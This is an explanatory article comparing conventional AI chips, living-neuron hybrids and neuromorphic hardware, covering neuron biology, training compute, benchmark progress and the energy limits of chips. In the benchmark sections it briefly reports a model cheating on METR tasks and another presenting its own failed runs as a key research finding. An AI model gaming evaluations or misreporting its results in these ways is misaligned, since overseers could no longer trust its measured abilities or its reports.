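# Three routes to machine intelligence: conventional chips, living neurons joined to electronics, and neuromorphic hardware

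## What are the three routes, and what separates them?

Machine intelligence is the ability of a built system to do things that otherwise take a mind, such as recognising a face, answering a question or steering a robot through a room. Nearly all the machine intelligence in use today is software running on ordinary digital chips. Of two much smaller research fields, one builds electronic circuits that copy features of the brain, and the other grows living nerve cells on electrodes and exchanges signals with them. The three routes differ in what physically does the computing.

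In conventional microelectronics, transistors (microscopic electrical switches) carry out arithmetic under the control of a program. The most important chips for AI are accelerators, which do many multiplications in parallel. The most familiar kind is the graphics processing unit, or GPU. A typical current example of this route is a data centre full of Nvidia GPUs running one of OpenAI's GPT models. Every frontier AI system runs on conventional chips.

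A living-neuron hybrid splits the computing between cultured neurons and a conventional computer. The neurons sit on a microelectrode array, a plate of small electrodes that stimulates them and records their activity. The commercial example is the CL1, made by the Australian company Cortical Labs, which advertises it as the first biological computer that customers can deploy code to. Researchers often call the living part "wetware". Potter's *Wetware-Hardware Hybrids* distinguishes computers augmented with living neurons from people augmented with electronics, such as deaf users of cochlear implants, and this route includes only the computers.

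Neuromorphic hardware uses electronic circuits, without living cells, to copy parts of the brain's design, such as artificial neurons that signal in pulses or memory placed beside the computation. One example is Hala Point, a research machine Intel built from its Loihi 2 chips.

### Neurons, synapses and the size of the brain

A neuron receives signals through branching fibres called dendrites and sends signals out through a single fibre called the axon. Incoming signals raise or lower the voltage across the cell's membrane. If the voltage near the start of the axon crosses a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, an electrical pulse lasting about a millisecond. The spike travels down the axon to the synapses, the junctions with other neurons, where it triggers the release of chemicals that cross a tiny gap and slightly change the next cell's voltage.

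Synapses differ in strength, and activity changes their strength in lasting ways. Most neuroscientists think this change, called plasticity, is the basis of learning. In Donald Hebb's classic account, when one cell repeatedly helps to fire another, some growth or metabolic change makes the first cell better at firing the second (summarised in Shankar, Pan and colleagues' 2025 survey of brain-inspired computing).

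The human brain is usually said to have 86 billion neurons. *The uniqueness of the human brain*, a 2024 review, repeats this figure and places 16 billion of them in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer sheet. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced the figure to a 2009 count of four male brains and calculated that the data support an average anywhere from 73 to 99 billion. A later count of five elderly women's brains, using the same technique, supports 61 to 73 billion, and nobody has a clear explanation for the difference. So 86 billion is usable as a round number, as long as the argument doesn't depend on the second digit.

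Each cortical neuron forms about 7,000 synapses, according to *Multiscale Mechanobiology in Brain Physiology and Diseases* (2022), for a total of about 150 trillion. The usual figure for the brain's power use is 20 watts, but *Physical principles for scalable neural recording* (2013) gives about 15 and *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* (2023) gives about 12. All three figures fall between 10 and 20 watts, roughly what one or two LED light bulbs draw.

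### The artificial neuron, and the computer underneath it

The artificial neuron keeps very little of this. It takes a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results along with a constant, and passes the total through a simple function:

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

A common choice of f turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. With inputs of 1 and 2, weights of 0.5 and −0.1, and a constant b of zero, the total and the output are both 0.3. If the second weight is −0.4 instead, the total is −0.3 and the output is zero. The weights represent the strengths of synapses, and the function represents the firing threshold. A deep neural network consists of many such units arranged in layers.

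Etter (2025), in *The brain as a blueprint*, lists the unit, the weight and the non-linear function among the ideas that deep learning took from biology. Deep networks resemble the brain much less in how they learn. Engineers train them by backpropagation, which computes how each weight should change to reduce the error in the final output. Etter calls this biologically implausible, partly because the error has to travel backwards through the same weights that carried the signal forwards, whereas synapses generally carry signals one way. The rule that real synapses follow is still unknown.

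Unlike a brain, an ordinary computer also keeps its memory separate from its processor (the "von Neumann architecture"), so it has to move a weight from memory to the processor before multiplying with it. Moving the weight can take far more energy than the arithmetic. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* (2026) cites about 20 femtojoules for adding two 32-bit numbers and 1.3 nanojoules for fetching them, roughly 64,000 times as much. Real accelerators spend less energy on fetching than that ratio implies, because they reuse each number many times after fetching it.

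In a brain, the synapse both stores a connection's strength and applies it, so the strength doesn't have to move from memory to a processor. Brains still use a lot of energy to send signals between cells, though. Levy and Calvert (2021) report that communication uses 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex.

### What the artificial neuron leaves out

In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem found a way to measure how much the weighted sum simplifies a real neuron. They fed spikes into a detailed computer simulation of a neuron and recorded when it fired. They then trained artificial networks to predict the same output from the same input, millisecond by millisecond. The size of the smallest network that succeeds is a rough measure of the neuron's complexity.

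They started with an integrate-and-fire neuron, a standard simplified model that adds up its inputs, slowly leaks charge and fires at a threshold. A network with a single hidden unit matched it. Then they tried a layer 5 pyramidal cell, one of the large neurons of the cortex, reconstructed from a rat. A thorough search of plain, fully connected networks found none that fit well. A temporal convolutional network, which scans a window of recent input, did fit well, with seven layers of 128 channels each. The journal version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), gives the requirement as five to eight layers. ELSC's *A deep network worth of computations hiding inside a single neuron*, a note from the group's own research centre, equates this to about 600 to 900 simple artificial neurons for one real cell.

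Most of the difficulty came from the NMDA receptor, a channel at the synapse that passes much more current when the chemical signal arrives while the surrounding membrane is already excited. Neighbouring inputs that arrive together can therefore have a larger effect than their separate effects added up, which a single weighted sum cannot reproduce. When the group removed the NMDA receptors from the simulation, a network with one hidden layer was enough.

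The target was a simulation of a rat cell, so any errors in the simulation carry over to the result. *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (Patel, Tanveer and colleagues, 2025) describes the cell as human. This mistake probably doesn't weaken the argument, because *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* (Shapira, Aizenbud and colleagues, 2025) reports that networks of a given depth imitate a human pyramidal cell less well than a rat one.

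A more serious problem is that the layer count depends on the kind of network used to imitate the neuron. *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues, 2023) describes a unit whose slowly fading internal memory makes it more like a real neuron. It predicted the same simulated cell's spikes as accurately as the convolutional network, with about 53,000 adjustable parameters, or 8,000 in a leaner variant, instead of about 10 million. Much of the convolutional network's size was therefore due to its being poorly suited to the task. *Dendrites and Efficiency* (2023) recounts that a 2003 study needed only two layers, but work from that period matched average firing rates and ignored the timing of individual spikes.

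It is also unclear whether the brain uses all this complexity. Predicting exactly how a cup of water splashes would take a large network too, but that wouldn't mean the water is doing much computing. From Beniaguev's result, we can safely conclude that one cortical neuron does considerably more than one weighted sum, but nobody can yet say how much more.

There is some evidence that AI might gain from more complex units. In *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons*, Spieler, Martius and Levina (2026) built networks in which they could trade the number of neurons against the complexity of each one while keeping the total number of parameters fixed. An intermediate balance worked best for predicting Wikipedia text character by character. When they quadrupled the number of parameters, the optimum moved from 512 neurons with 15 memory units each to 1,024 neurons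 with 25. These networks are tiny beside commercial language models, and it is unknown whether the same would happen at that scale.

### Substrate and algorithm

All of those experiments, including those with brain-like units, ran as software on conventional computers. The substrate is the physical material that computes, and the algorithm is the procedure it carries out. People often confuse the two when they talk about brain-like machines.

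A spiking neural network, whose units communicate by timed pulses, is an algorithm, and it can run on a GPU. Patel and colleagues list two main ways to prepare a network for a neuromorphic chip, and in one of them engineers train it on standard digital hardware and then copy the weights to the chip. Conventional machines have even simulated large pieces of cortex, but they used a lot of power to do it. *AHaH Computing* (2014) describes an IBM simulation with 1 billion neurons and 10 trillion synapses that occupied 147,456 processors and drew an estimated 2.9 megawatts. At that rate, simulating a human-scale cortex in real time would have needed over 7 gigawatts. The processors are old, but the mismatch between the algorithm and the hardware is clear.

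Conversely, neuromorphic hardware can run ordinary deep learning. Some of these chips contain a crossbar, a grid of adjustable resistors. Voltages applied to the rows drive a current through each resistor, proportional to the voltage and to the resistor's stored setting. The currents add up along each column, so the crossbar physically computes a weighted sum in one step, without needing spikes.

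So a claim that "brain-like AI" saves energy needs to specify the hardware and the source of the saving. The accuracy of a spiking network on a GPU doesn't show how much power a neuromorphic chip would draw. If a neuromorphic chip does save energy, the saving may come from storing the weights next to where the arithmetic is done rather than from spikes.

The distinction barely applies to living neurons. Nobody can load a set of trained weights into a culture. The cells have their own plasticity, and the experimenter controls the encoder that turns the task into stimulation, the decoder that turns spikes into actions, and any feedback the cells receive.

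### Other ways of dividing the field

Patel and colleagues, two of the seven from Cortical Labs, sort the field into hardware, software and wetware. These categories resemble the three routes but don't match them. "Hardware" means neuromorphic chips and other spike-based silicon, "wetware" means living neural systems, and "software" means brain-inspired computational models, whatever they run on. GPUs have no category of their own. That is reasonable for a survey of neuroscience-inspired AI, which is what they intended, but it means that one category is a family of algorithms while the other two are physical substrates.

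Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who then directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, gave an older list of routes to machine intelligence in a 2014 essay for The Conversation. He sorted them by how the builders would arrive at a design. They might borrow principles from the brain, work top-down from mathematics, rely on brute computing force (by breeding programs with genetic algorithms, say), or copy a brain outright. An indirect path would be to enhance human intelligence first. He ranked these partly by how well the builders would understand the result. He used "neuromorphic AI" to mean a design with elements borrowed from biology, on any machine, while engineers now use "neuromorphic" mainly for a kind of chip. His list doesn't include devices that compute with living neurons.

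The same systems therefore land in different places:

| System | What does the computing | Domain in Patel and colleagues | Nearest path in Bostrom's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model on GPUs | Conventional chips | Software, as far as the brain inspired it | Borrowed principles, plus brute force |
| Spiking network on GPUs | Conventional chips | Software | Borrowed principles |
| Hala Point | Neuromorphic hardware | Hardware | Borrowed principles |
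| CL1 | Living neurons joined to electronics | Wetware | None |
| Emulated human brain | Conventional chips, most likely | None of its own | Whole brain emulation |

Whole brain emulation differs from the three routes because it aims to reproduce one particular mind. In Bostrom's description, technicians would preserve a brain, slice it thinly and image the slices under microscopes. Software would trace the connections between neurons and combine that map with models of each type of neuron, and the resulting simulation would run on a very large computer. The copy would succeed if it behaved like the original person, whereas a language model or a neuromorphic chip only has to do its task well. Cultured neurons are no closer to emulation, because they form new connections in the dish instead of reproducing those in a particular person's brain. Bostrom expected emulation research to lead to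 neuromorphic AI, in his sense of the term, before it produced even a crude copy of a person.

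## How do conventional chips produce intelligence, and how far have they come?

Most of the arithmetic in a language model is the weighted sums that artificial neurons compute. The model's abilities come from doing a huge number of these sums with weights adjusted by training. The hardware, the training method and the network design have all developed around doing them quickly.

### What the accelerator does

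The neurons in a layer all receive the same inputs, so a computer can store their weights as a table, or matrix, with one row for each neuron. Multiplying the matrix by the list of inputs gives every neuron's sum at once. The computer can also set many lists of inputs side by side as a second matrix and multiply the two matrices.

A GPU does this by cutting both matrices into small tiles. It copies a few tiles at a time into fast memory beside its arithmetic circuits, where thousands of circuits multiply and add in parallel. Multiplying two matrices of 4,096 rows and columns takes about 137 billion operations but involves only 50 million numbers, including the result, so the chip can do up to 2,700 operations for each number it moves. With a single list of inputs, it does only two operations per weight fetched, and the circuits spend most of their time waiting for memory. AI companies therefore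 process many users' requests together.

### Learning to predict the next token

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Software turns each token into a list of numbers, the model's layers transform the lists, and the last layer gives a probability to every token that might come next. To write, the program picks a token using those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

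During training, the model makes the same prediction for each token in a passage, and the training program measures the error as −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The error is 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 4.6 when p is 0.01. Nobody has to label the data, because the correct answer is always the next token in the text. The usual explanation for how such a simple objective can produce broad abilities is that predicting text well requires them. For example, a model has to be able to add to reliably predict the number after the equals sign in a sum.

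Backpropagation then computes how to change the weights. The neuron in the earlier example has inputs of 1 and 2, weights of 0.5 and −0.1 and an output of 0.3. If the right output was 1, the squared error is (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49. As the first weight rises, the error changes at a rate of 2 × (0.3 − 1) × 1 = −1.4. The rate for the second weight is −2.8, because its input is twice as large. Both rates are negative, so both weights should go up. Raising each weight by 0.05 times the size of its rate gives weights of 0.57 and 0.04, which bring the output to 0.65 and the squared error down to about 0.12.

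In a deep network, a weight in an early layer affects the error only through the layers after it. Backpropagation works backwards from the output, multiplying the rates of change layer by layer, so a single pass gives the rate at which the error changes with each weight. Most of this is also matrix multiplication, which the same chip does equally well.

In 2017, Vaswani and colleagues, mostly at Google, introduced the transformer, the network design behind most language models, in *Attention Is All You Need*. The transformer's main operation, attention, processes each token by combining information from other tokens, giving more weight to those that matter most for the prediction. Earlier language networks typically processed words in order, so the chip had to finish each word before starting the next. A transformer can process all the tokens of a training passage at once, which suits a GPU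 much better.

### How much arithmetic training takes

A common approximation for the training compute of a language model is:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The parameters are the adjustable numbers in the network, nearly all of them weights. For each token, the forward pass uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. The backward pass takes about 4 more, because it computes how the error depends on each layer's weights and how it depends on that layer's inputs. The formula leaves out the comparisons between tokens that attention makes, which take up a larger share of the computation as passages get longer.

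For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of text:

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

If 10,000 chips each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, together they do 4 × 10¹⁸ per second, and the run takes about 1.6 million seconds, or 18 days. The per-chip speed is roughly 40% of the theoretical peak of an Nvidia H100, a GPU introduced in 2022. Llama 3 70B, a model of about this size that Meta trained in 2024, took 6.4 million GPU-hours on H100s, according to its model card. Spread over 10,000 chips, that would be 27 days. The 18-day estimate is therefore roughly right but somewhat low. It also leaves out failed experiments and any training after the text prediction.

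### Rewards and longer answers

A model trained only to predict text may continue a question with another question, because lists of questions are common online. Developers therefore train it further on examples of good answers, then with reinforcement learning, in which it learns from scores for its own attempts.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a programming problem and two of them pass the tests. If a pass scores 1 and a failure 0, the average score is 0.25. A common method raises the probability of the tokens in the two successful attempts in proportion to 0.75, the amount by which they beat the average, and lowers the probability of the tokens in the other six in proportion to 0.25, the amount by which they fell short. Over many problems, steps such as checking intermediate results can become more frequent because attempts that include them pass more often.

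Reinforcement learning needs a reliable way to score results. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, credits the method with gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. It is harder to use when success is poorly defined or takes a long time to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

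A trained model can also improve its answer by first writing out its reasoning (a "chain of thought"). The network can do only a limited number of sequential steps for each token, but every new token adds another pass through the network, which can use the earlier results. Each pass uses about 2 FLOP per parameter, so a 100-token answer from the 70-billion-parameter model takes about 1.4 × 10¹³ FLOP, and 10,000 tokens of reasoning take a hundred times as much.

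*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* describes a test of GPT-6 Astra, a model OpenAI released in September 2026, working without written reasoning. The testers estimated the length of task, measured by how long a person takes, at which the model succeeds half the time. It is probably 15 to 40 minutes, but could be as short as 8 minutes or as long as an hour. Their earlier median forecast was that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028. Latent Space, an AI newsletter, calls Astra "lightly looped", which presumably means that each token goes through some of the layers more than once. That would let the model do more steps in sequence without writing anything, and might explain part of the jump.

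### Why this route took the lead

In 2012, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton at the University of Toronto entered a deep network in the ImageNet competition, where programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories. The right category was missing from the network's top five guesses 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. The researchers trained the network in about a week on two Nvidia graphics cards made for video games.

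Those graphics cards were already cheap and plentiful because games need the same arithmetic on millions of pixels. Gamers had in effect paid for their development. Sara Hooker (2020) argues in *The Hardware Lottery* that research ideas often win because they suit the available hardware, not because they are better than the alternatives. If she is right, the lead of conventional chips is weaker evidence against the other two routes than it looks.

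The same combination of layers, backpropagation and a lot of data works for images, speech, text and code, so an improvement for one use often helps with the others. It also works for robots. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* describes Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorting parts on working Mercedes-Benz lines with a 96% success rate.

Finally, digital weights can be copied exactly. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, fits in a 140-gigabyte file. After training the model once, a company can run that same file on thousands of machines. Nobody can copy what one culture of neurons has learned into another.

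### The leading models in November 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and OpenAI followed with GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second on a composite of many tests, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. But the order depends on the test. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, biology and law, but rates it poor at software engineering.

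The companies themselves claim more. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says the new models solved two open problems in black hole physics and formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. OpenAI claims that GPT-6.2 Astra beats Fable 5.2 by 5.5 percentage points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at about 5% of the cost per task. But IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) notes that Astra's score covers all 122 tasks and Fable's only 113, because the leaderboard excluded nine that involved a fallback model.

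Both new models still have obvious faults. On a test of factual knowledge, Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Astra guessed 59% of the time when it didn't know the answer, a measure called the hallucination rate. It also scored no higher than GPT-6 Astra on the company's index of coding agents.

### How quickly the scores have risen

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive games that come without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.50%, according to the revised version of ARC Prize's paper. By 3 September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% at a cost of $26,000, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

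That score comes from ARC Prize's Standard harness. A harness is the software that passes information to a model and carries out its actions, and this one also lets the model keep notes as it plays. The same model scored 99.9% with a different harness, the Provider Adapter, and EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) notes that OpenAI's announcement highlighted this figure. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed to manage the model's context, so 62.7% is the fairer number for comparing companies. The rise within six months is very large with either harness.

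FrontierMath Tier 4 consists of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. The best model solved about 5% of the original 50 problems in July 2025. Epoch later corrected errors in the benchmark and cut this tier to 43 problems, and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the new set in September 2026. These corrections can't account for most of the gap between the two scores. Epoch has since declared the tier saturated, meaning its problems are no longer hard enough to distinguish the best models from one another.

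The Epoch Capabilities Index gets around saturation by combining many benchmarks into one scale, so that easy tests can compare weak models and hard tests can compare strong ones. Epoch's scores are about 126 for GPT-4 (March 2023), 150 for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 167 for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026). The points aren't percentages, have no natural unit and are useful mainly for comparing rates of progress. Epoch puts the recent rate at about 14 points a year.

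### Task horizons and their ceiling

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress in human working time. It pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. As a review on the personal blog emptysqua.re explains, METR takes the geometric mean of the successful people's times as the length of the task. It then gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve:

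chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which its chance of success is one half. A two-hour horizon therefore describes the difficulty of the tasks, measured by the time a person needs, and the model may finish them much faster.

The horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025. It doubled roughly every seven months over that period, and more recent estimates of the doubling time are closer to four months. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks, and most of the new values fell within the old margins of error.

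The curve assumes that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. In the new fit, tasks that take humans about 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take about 2 minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The time horizon can double at regular intervals even when the real rate of progress changes greatly.

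By spring 2026, METR had too few long tasks to measure the leading models reliably. It estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that only 5 of the 228 tasks take people that long. In June, METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated on some tasks. Its horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if those runs were excluded, and over 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement.

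On 20 November, METR published results from its next round of evaluations in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America, the update adds much longer tasks and some that depend on judgment. Progress on some capabilities is still exponential, but models do worse when judgment matters. For instance, when models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

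### Can these systems do a whole job?

Epoch tested this by giving models tasks that its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research, and marking the results by the standards staff apply to colleagues (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision.

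GPT-6 Astra made one of the mistakes that is hard to imagine from a competent researcher. In a pilot experiment, it set the token limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer, and it then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Anyone reading only the write-up could easily have believed it. However, Epoch had to drop one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the exercise with six models, including the two newest, and again none met the standard for an employee.

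AI agents score lower on freelance work. The Remote Labor Index measures how often an agent completes a real freelance project, such as an animation or an architectural drawing, at least as well as a paid professional. The best agent scored 2.5% when the benchmark came out. In *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the Center for AI Safety later measured 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, which is now several releases old. Part of that increase may come from better software around the model.

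Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR's trend with OpenAI's data on its own research tasks. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's systems completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly than the trend predicted. Naam attributes the gap to benchmarks favouring tidy tasks with a clear pass or fail over the messy tasks of real work.

However, The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR investigated Anthropic for 11 weeks and found that its models' benchmark scores have grown about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI and rules out faster growth in training compute as the cause. Staff using the best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive on average, but this figure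 comes from informal polls and interviews, and the company's measured rate of progress has only about doubled.

Both findings can be true, because an assistant can speed up a research team without being able to finish long projects alone. Anthropic's researchers still direct the work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people at OpenAI had to intervene in over half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours.

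## What could stop conventional chips from going further?

Better AI models have mostly used more computation. Companies can get more of it by running more chips, which takes money, electricity and factories, or by doing more arithmetic with each joule of energy, which physics eventually limits. The case for brain-inspired hardware depends partly on how close those physical limits are.

### Why shrinking transistors stopped being enough

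For about three decades, engineers could shrink transistors without making chips run hotter. Switching a transistor takes energy proportional to C × V², where V is the supply voltage and C is the capacitance, the amount of charge the transistor and its wire hold per volt. Suppose a new generation cuts every length and the voltage to 0.7 of their old values. The energy per switch falls to 0.7 × 0.7² = 0.34. The transistor also switches about 1.4 times as fast, so its power falls to 0.49. Its area also falls to 0.49, so each square millimetre gives off as much heat as before. Engineers call this Dennard scaling, after Robert Dennard of IBM.

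Dennard scaling, which kept heat per unit area constant as transistors shrank, broke down in the mid-2000s because the supply voltage stopped falling. A transistor leaks some current even when it is off, and at room temperature an ideal one needs about 60 millivolts to change its current tenfold, so lowering the voltage leaves less difference between on and off. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) points out that at the theoretical minimum supply of 36 millivolts, the two currents would differ only about fourfold. Chips today run at roughly 0.7 volts. At a fixed voltage, shrinking a transistor's dimensions to 0.7 times their previous size cuts the energy per switch only to 0.7 times its previous value, while twice as many transistors fit into the same area. Heat per square millimetre therefore rises by 43% even if the clock gets no faster.

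In slides using Intel data, Borkar (2013) projected that transistor density would keep nearly doubling each generation while voltage and clock speed stayed almost flat. Horowitz (2014) concluded in *Computing's Energy Problem (and what we can do about it)* that power had replaced transistor count as the main limit on performance.

Liu, Mo and colleagues (2026) report in *Joule is FLOP* that large matrix multiplications push Nvidia's B200 GPU to its power cap of about 1,000 watts, and the chip then slows its own clock. The time a calculation takes is then roughly its energy divided by the cap. They rewrote one multiplication to use 5.6% less energy than the best version in Nvidia's library, and it ran 5.19% faster despite taking slightly more clock cycles.

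### Fetching a number costs more than using it

*Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* (2026) restates Horowitz's energy figures for 45-nanometre chips. *The Rise of Low Precision Floating Point* (Lemieux and Overton, 2026) gives newer figures for 7-nanometre technology, the generation used for Nvidia's A100 GPU. A picojoule (pJ) is a trillionth of a joule.

| Operation | 45 nm (Horowitz) | 7 nm (Lemieux and Overton) |
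|---|---|---|
| One floating-point addition or multiplication, 16 or 32 bits | 0.4–3.7 pJ | 0.11–1.31 pJ |
| Fetching 64 bits from memory on the chip | 10–100 pJ | 7.5 pJ (small memory) |
| Fetching 64 bits from ordinary memory chips (DRAM) | 1,300–2,600 pJ | 1,300 pJ |
| Fetching 64 bits from stacked memory beside the chip | – | 350 pJ |

The energy used for arithmetic fell to roughly a third between the two columns, while the energy used by ordinary DRAM fell much less. Most of the energy for a fetch goes into charging wires. Ho and colleagues found that a wire's capacitance per centimetre had barely changed since 2007, even as transistors shrank.

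For an H100, Vartziotis, Kosteli and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Watt-hours*, use 0.52 pJ for each 16-bit operation and 11.68 pJ for each bit from stacked memory. The second figure is about twice what the table implies because it includes moving the bit across the GPU. Fetching a 16-bit weight therefore takes 16 × 11.68 = 187 pJ, and using it for one multiplication and one addition takes 1.04 pJ. If the chip uses the weight r times for each fetch:

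energy per use = 187/r + 1.04 pJ

The fetch accounts for 99% of the energy at r = 1, half at r = 180 and 15% at r = 1,000. *Dark Memory and Accelerator-Rich System* (2016) concluded that specialised arithmetic circuits bring large energy savings only when the memory is mostly idle.

Keeping the weights on the chip would avoid the problem, but they don't fit. The H100's main on-chip cache holds 50 megabytes, so a 140-gigabyte model would need the caches of 2,800 H100s. *More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025) notes that on-chip memory has also almost stopped shrinking with new manufacturing processes.

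### Sharing the cost of a fetch

When a language model writes for a single user, it needs every weight once per token. For a model with 70 billion parameters, that means 13 joules of fetching for 0.07 joules of arithmetic. If the same fetch serves 180 users at once, each user's share falls to 0.07 joules. Olin-Ammentorp describes the effect of this batching with a simple formula:

energy per token ≈ m + k/b

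Here b is the number of requests in the batch, k is the fixed energy for loading the weights, and m is the energy each request adds. Large batches make k/b negligible, but each user waits longer between tokens.

Users also can't share the stored results that attention needs for every earlier token in a conversation, so the chip has to fetch each user's separately. Long conversations therefore raise m, and changing the batch size doesn't reduce it.

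Small batches also waste arithmetic. A GPU multiplies tiles of fixed size and fills any empty rows with zeros. Karfakis, Yao and colleagues (2026) report in *TokenJoule* that, on an A100 running an 8-billion-parameter model, this padding raised the number of matrix operations up to 64-fold and accounted for up to a fifth of the energy used above idle.

When a chip trains a model or reads a long prompt, it uses each weight for thousands of tokens at once, so moving data takes a smaller share of the energy. In the standard version of a large matrix multiplication on a B200, Liu and colleagues attribute 17.9% of the energy to moving data, including 3.8% to reading DRAM. A design that eliminated this movement and changed nothing else would save less than a fifth of the energy. Crossbars, which multiply inside the memory, could save much more when a model serves a few users who want quick answers.

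### Mead's factor of 1,000

Carver Mead, who founded neuromorphic engineering at Caltech in the 1980s, blames wires for most of the waste in digital design. In *Neuromorphic Engineering*, Mead (2022) estimates that the general-purpose digital systems of 2010 lost a factor of more than 1,000 because they used so few signals where those signals originated. He thought the systems of 2022 were perhaps a bit better.

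This overstates the advantage a neuromorphic chip has over a GPU. Mead adds that special-purpose digital chips have already cut the power for a given operation by 10 to 1,000 times by keeping data local, and an AI accelerator is partly a chip of that kind. Some of the loss surely remains, since the 17.9% on the B200 leaves out the wires inside the arithmetic circuits, but moving memory closer is unlikely to yield another factor of 1,000 by itself.

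### How far efficiency can still rise

In 1961, Rolf Landauer of IBM argued that erasing a bit must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. Erasure turns two possible states into one, and the entropy this removes from the memory has to go into the surroundings. At 300 kelvin, about room temperature:

1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 = 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules

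One 16-bit operation on an H100 uses about 180 million times Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. This ratio exaggerates the room for improvement, because each operation erases many bits and because random thermal motion would constantly flip bits held with so little energy. Ho and colleagues put the practical minimum for switching a transistor at 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules, roughly 10 to 350 times Landauer's limit. *Thermodynamic Constraints in Dynamic Random-Access Memory Cells* (2025) reports that cells of DRAM, ordinary computer memory, stayed above the limit even with effectively unlimited time for each erasure.

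A reversible computer avoids erasing information, so it could in principle use less energy than the Landauer limit, the minimum needed to erase a bit. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025) reviews several theoretical designs, but none competes with ordinary chips.

Ho and colleagues estimated the maximum energy efficiency of CMOS, the standard technology for digital chips, by adding the energy used by transistors and wires. For the transistors, they multiplied the energy per switch by the 30 to 3,000 switches that one 4-bit operation might need. For the wires, they multiplied capacitance per metre, average length, number of wires and the square of the voltage. They sampled each quantity from a plausible range and got a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule.

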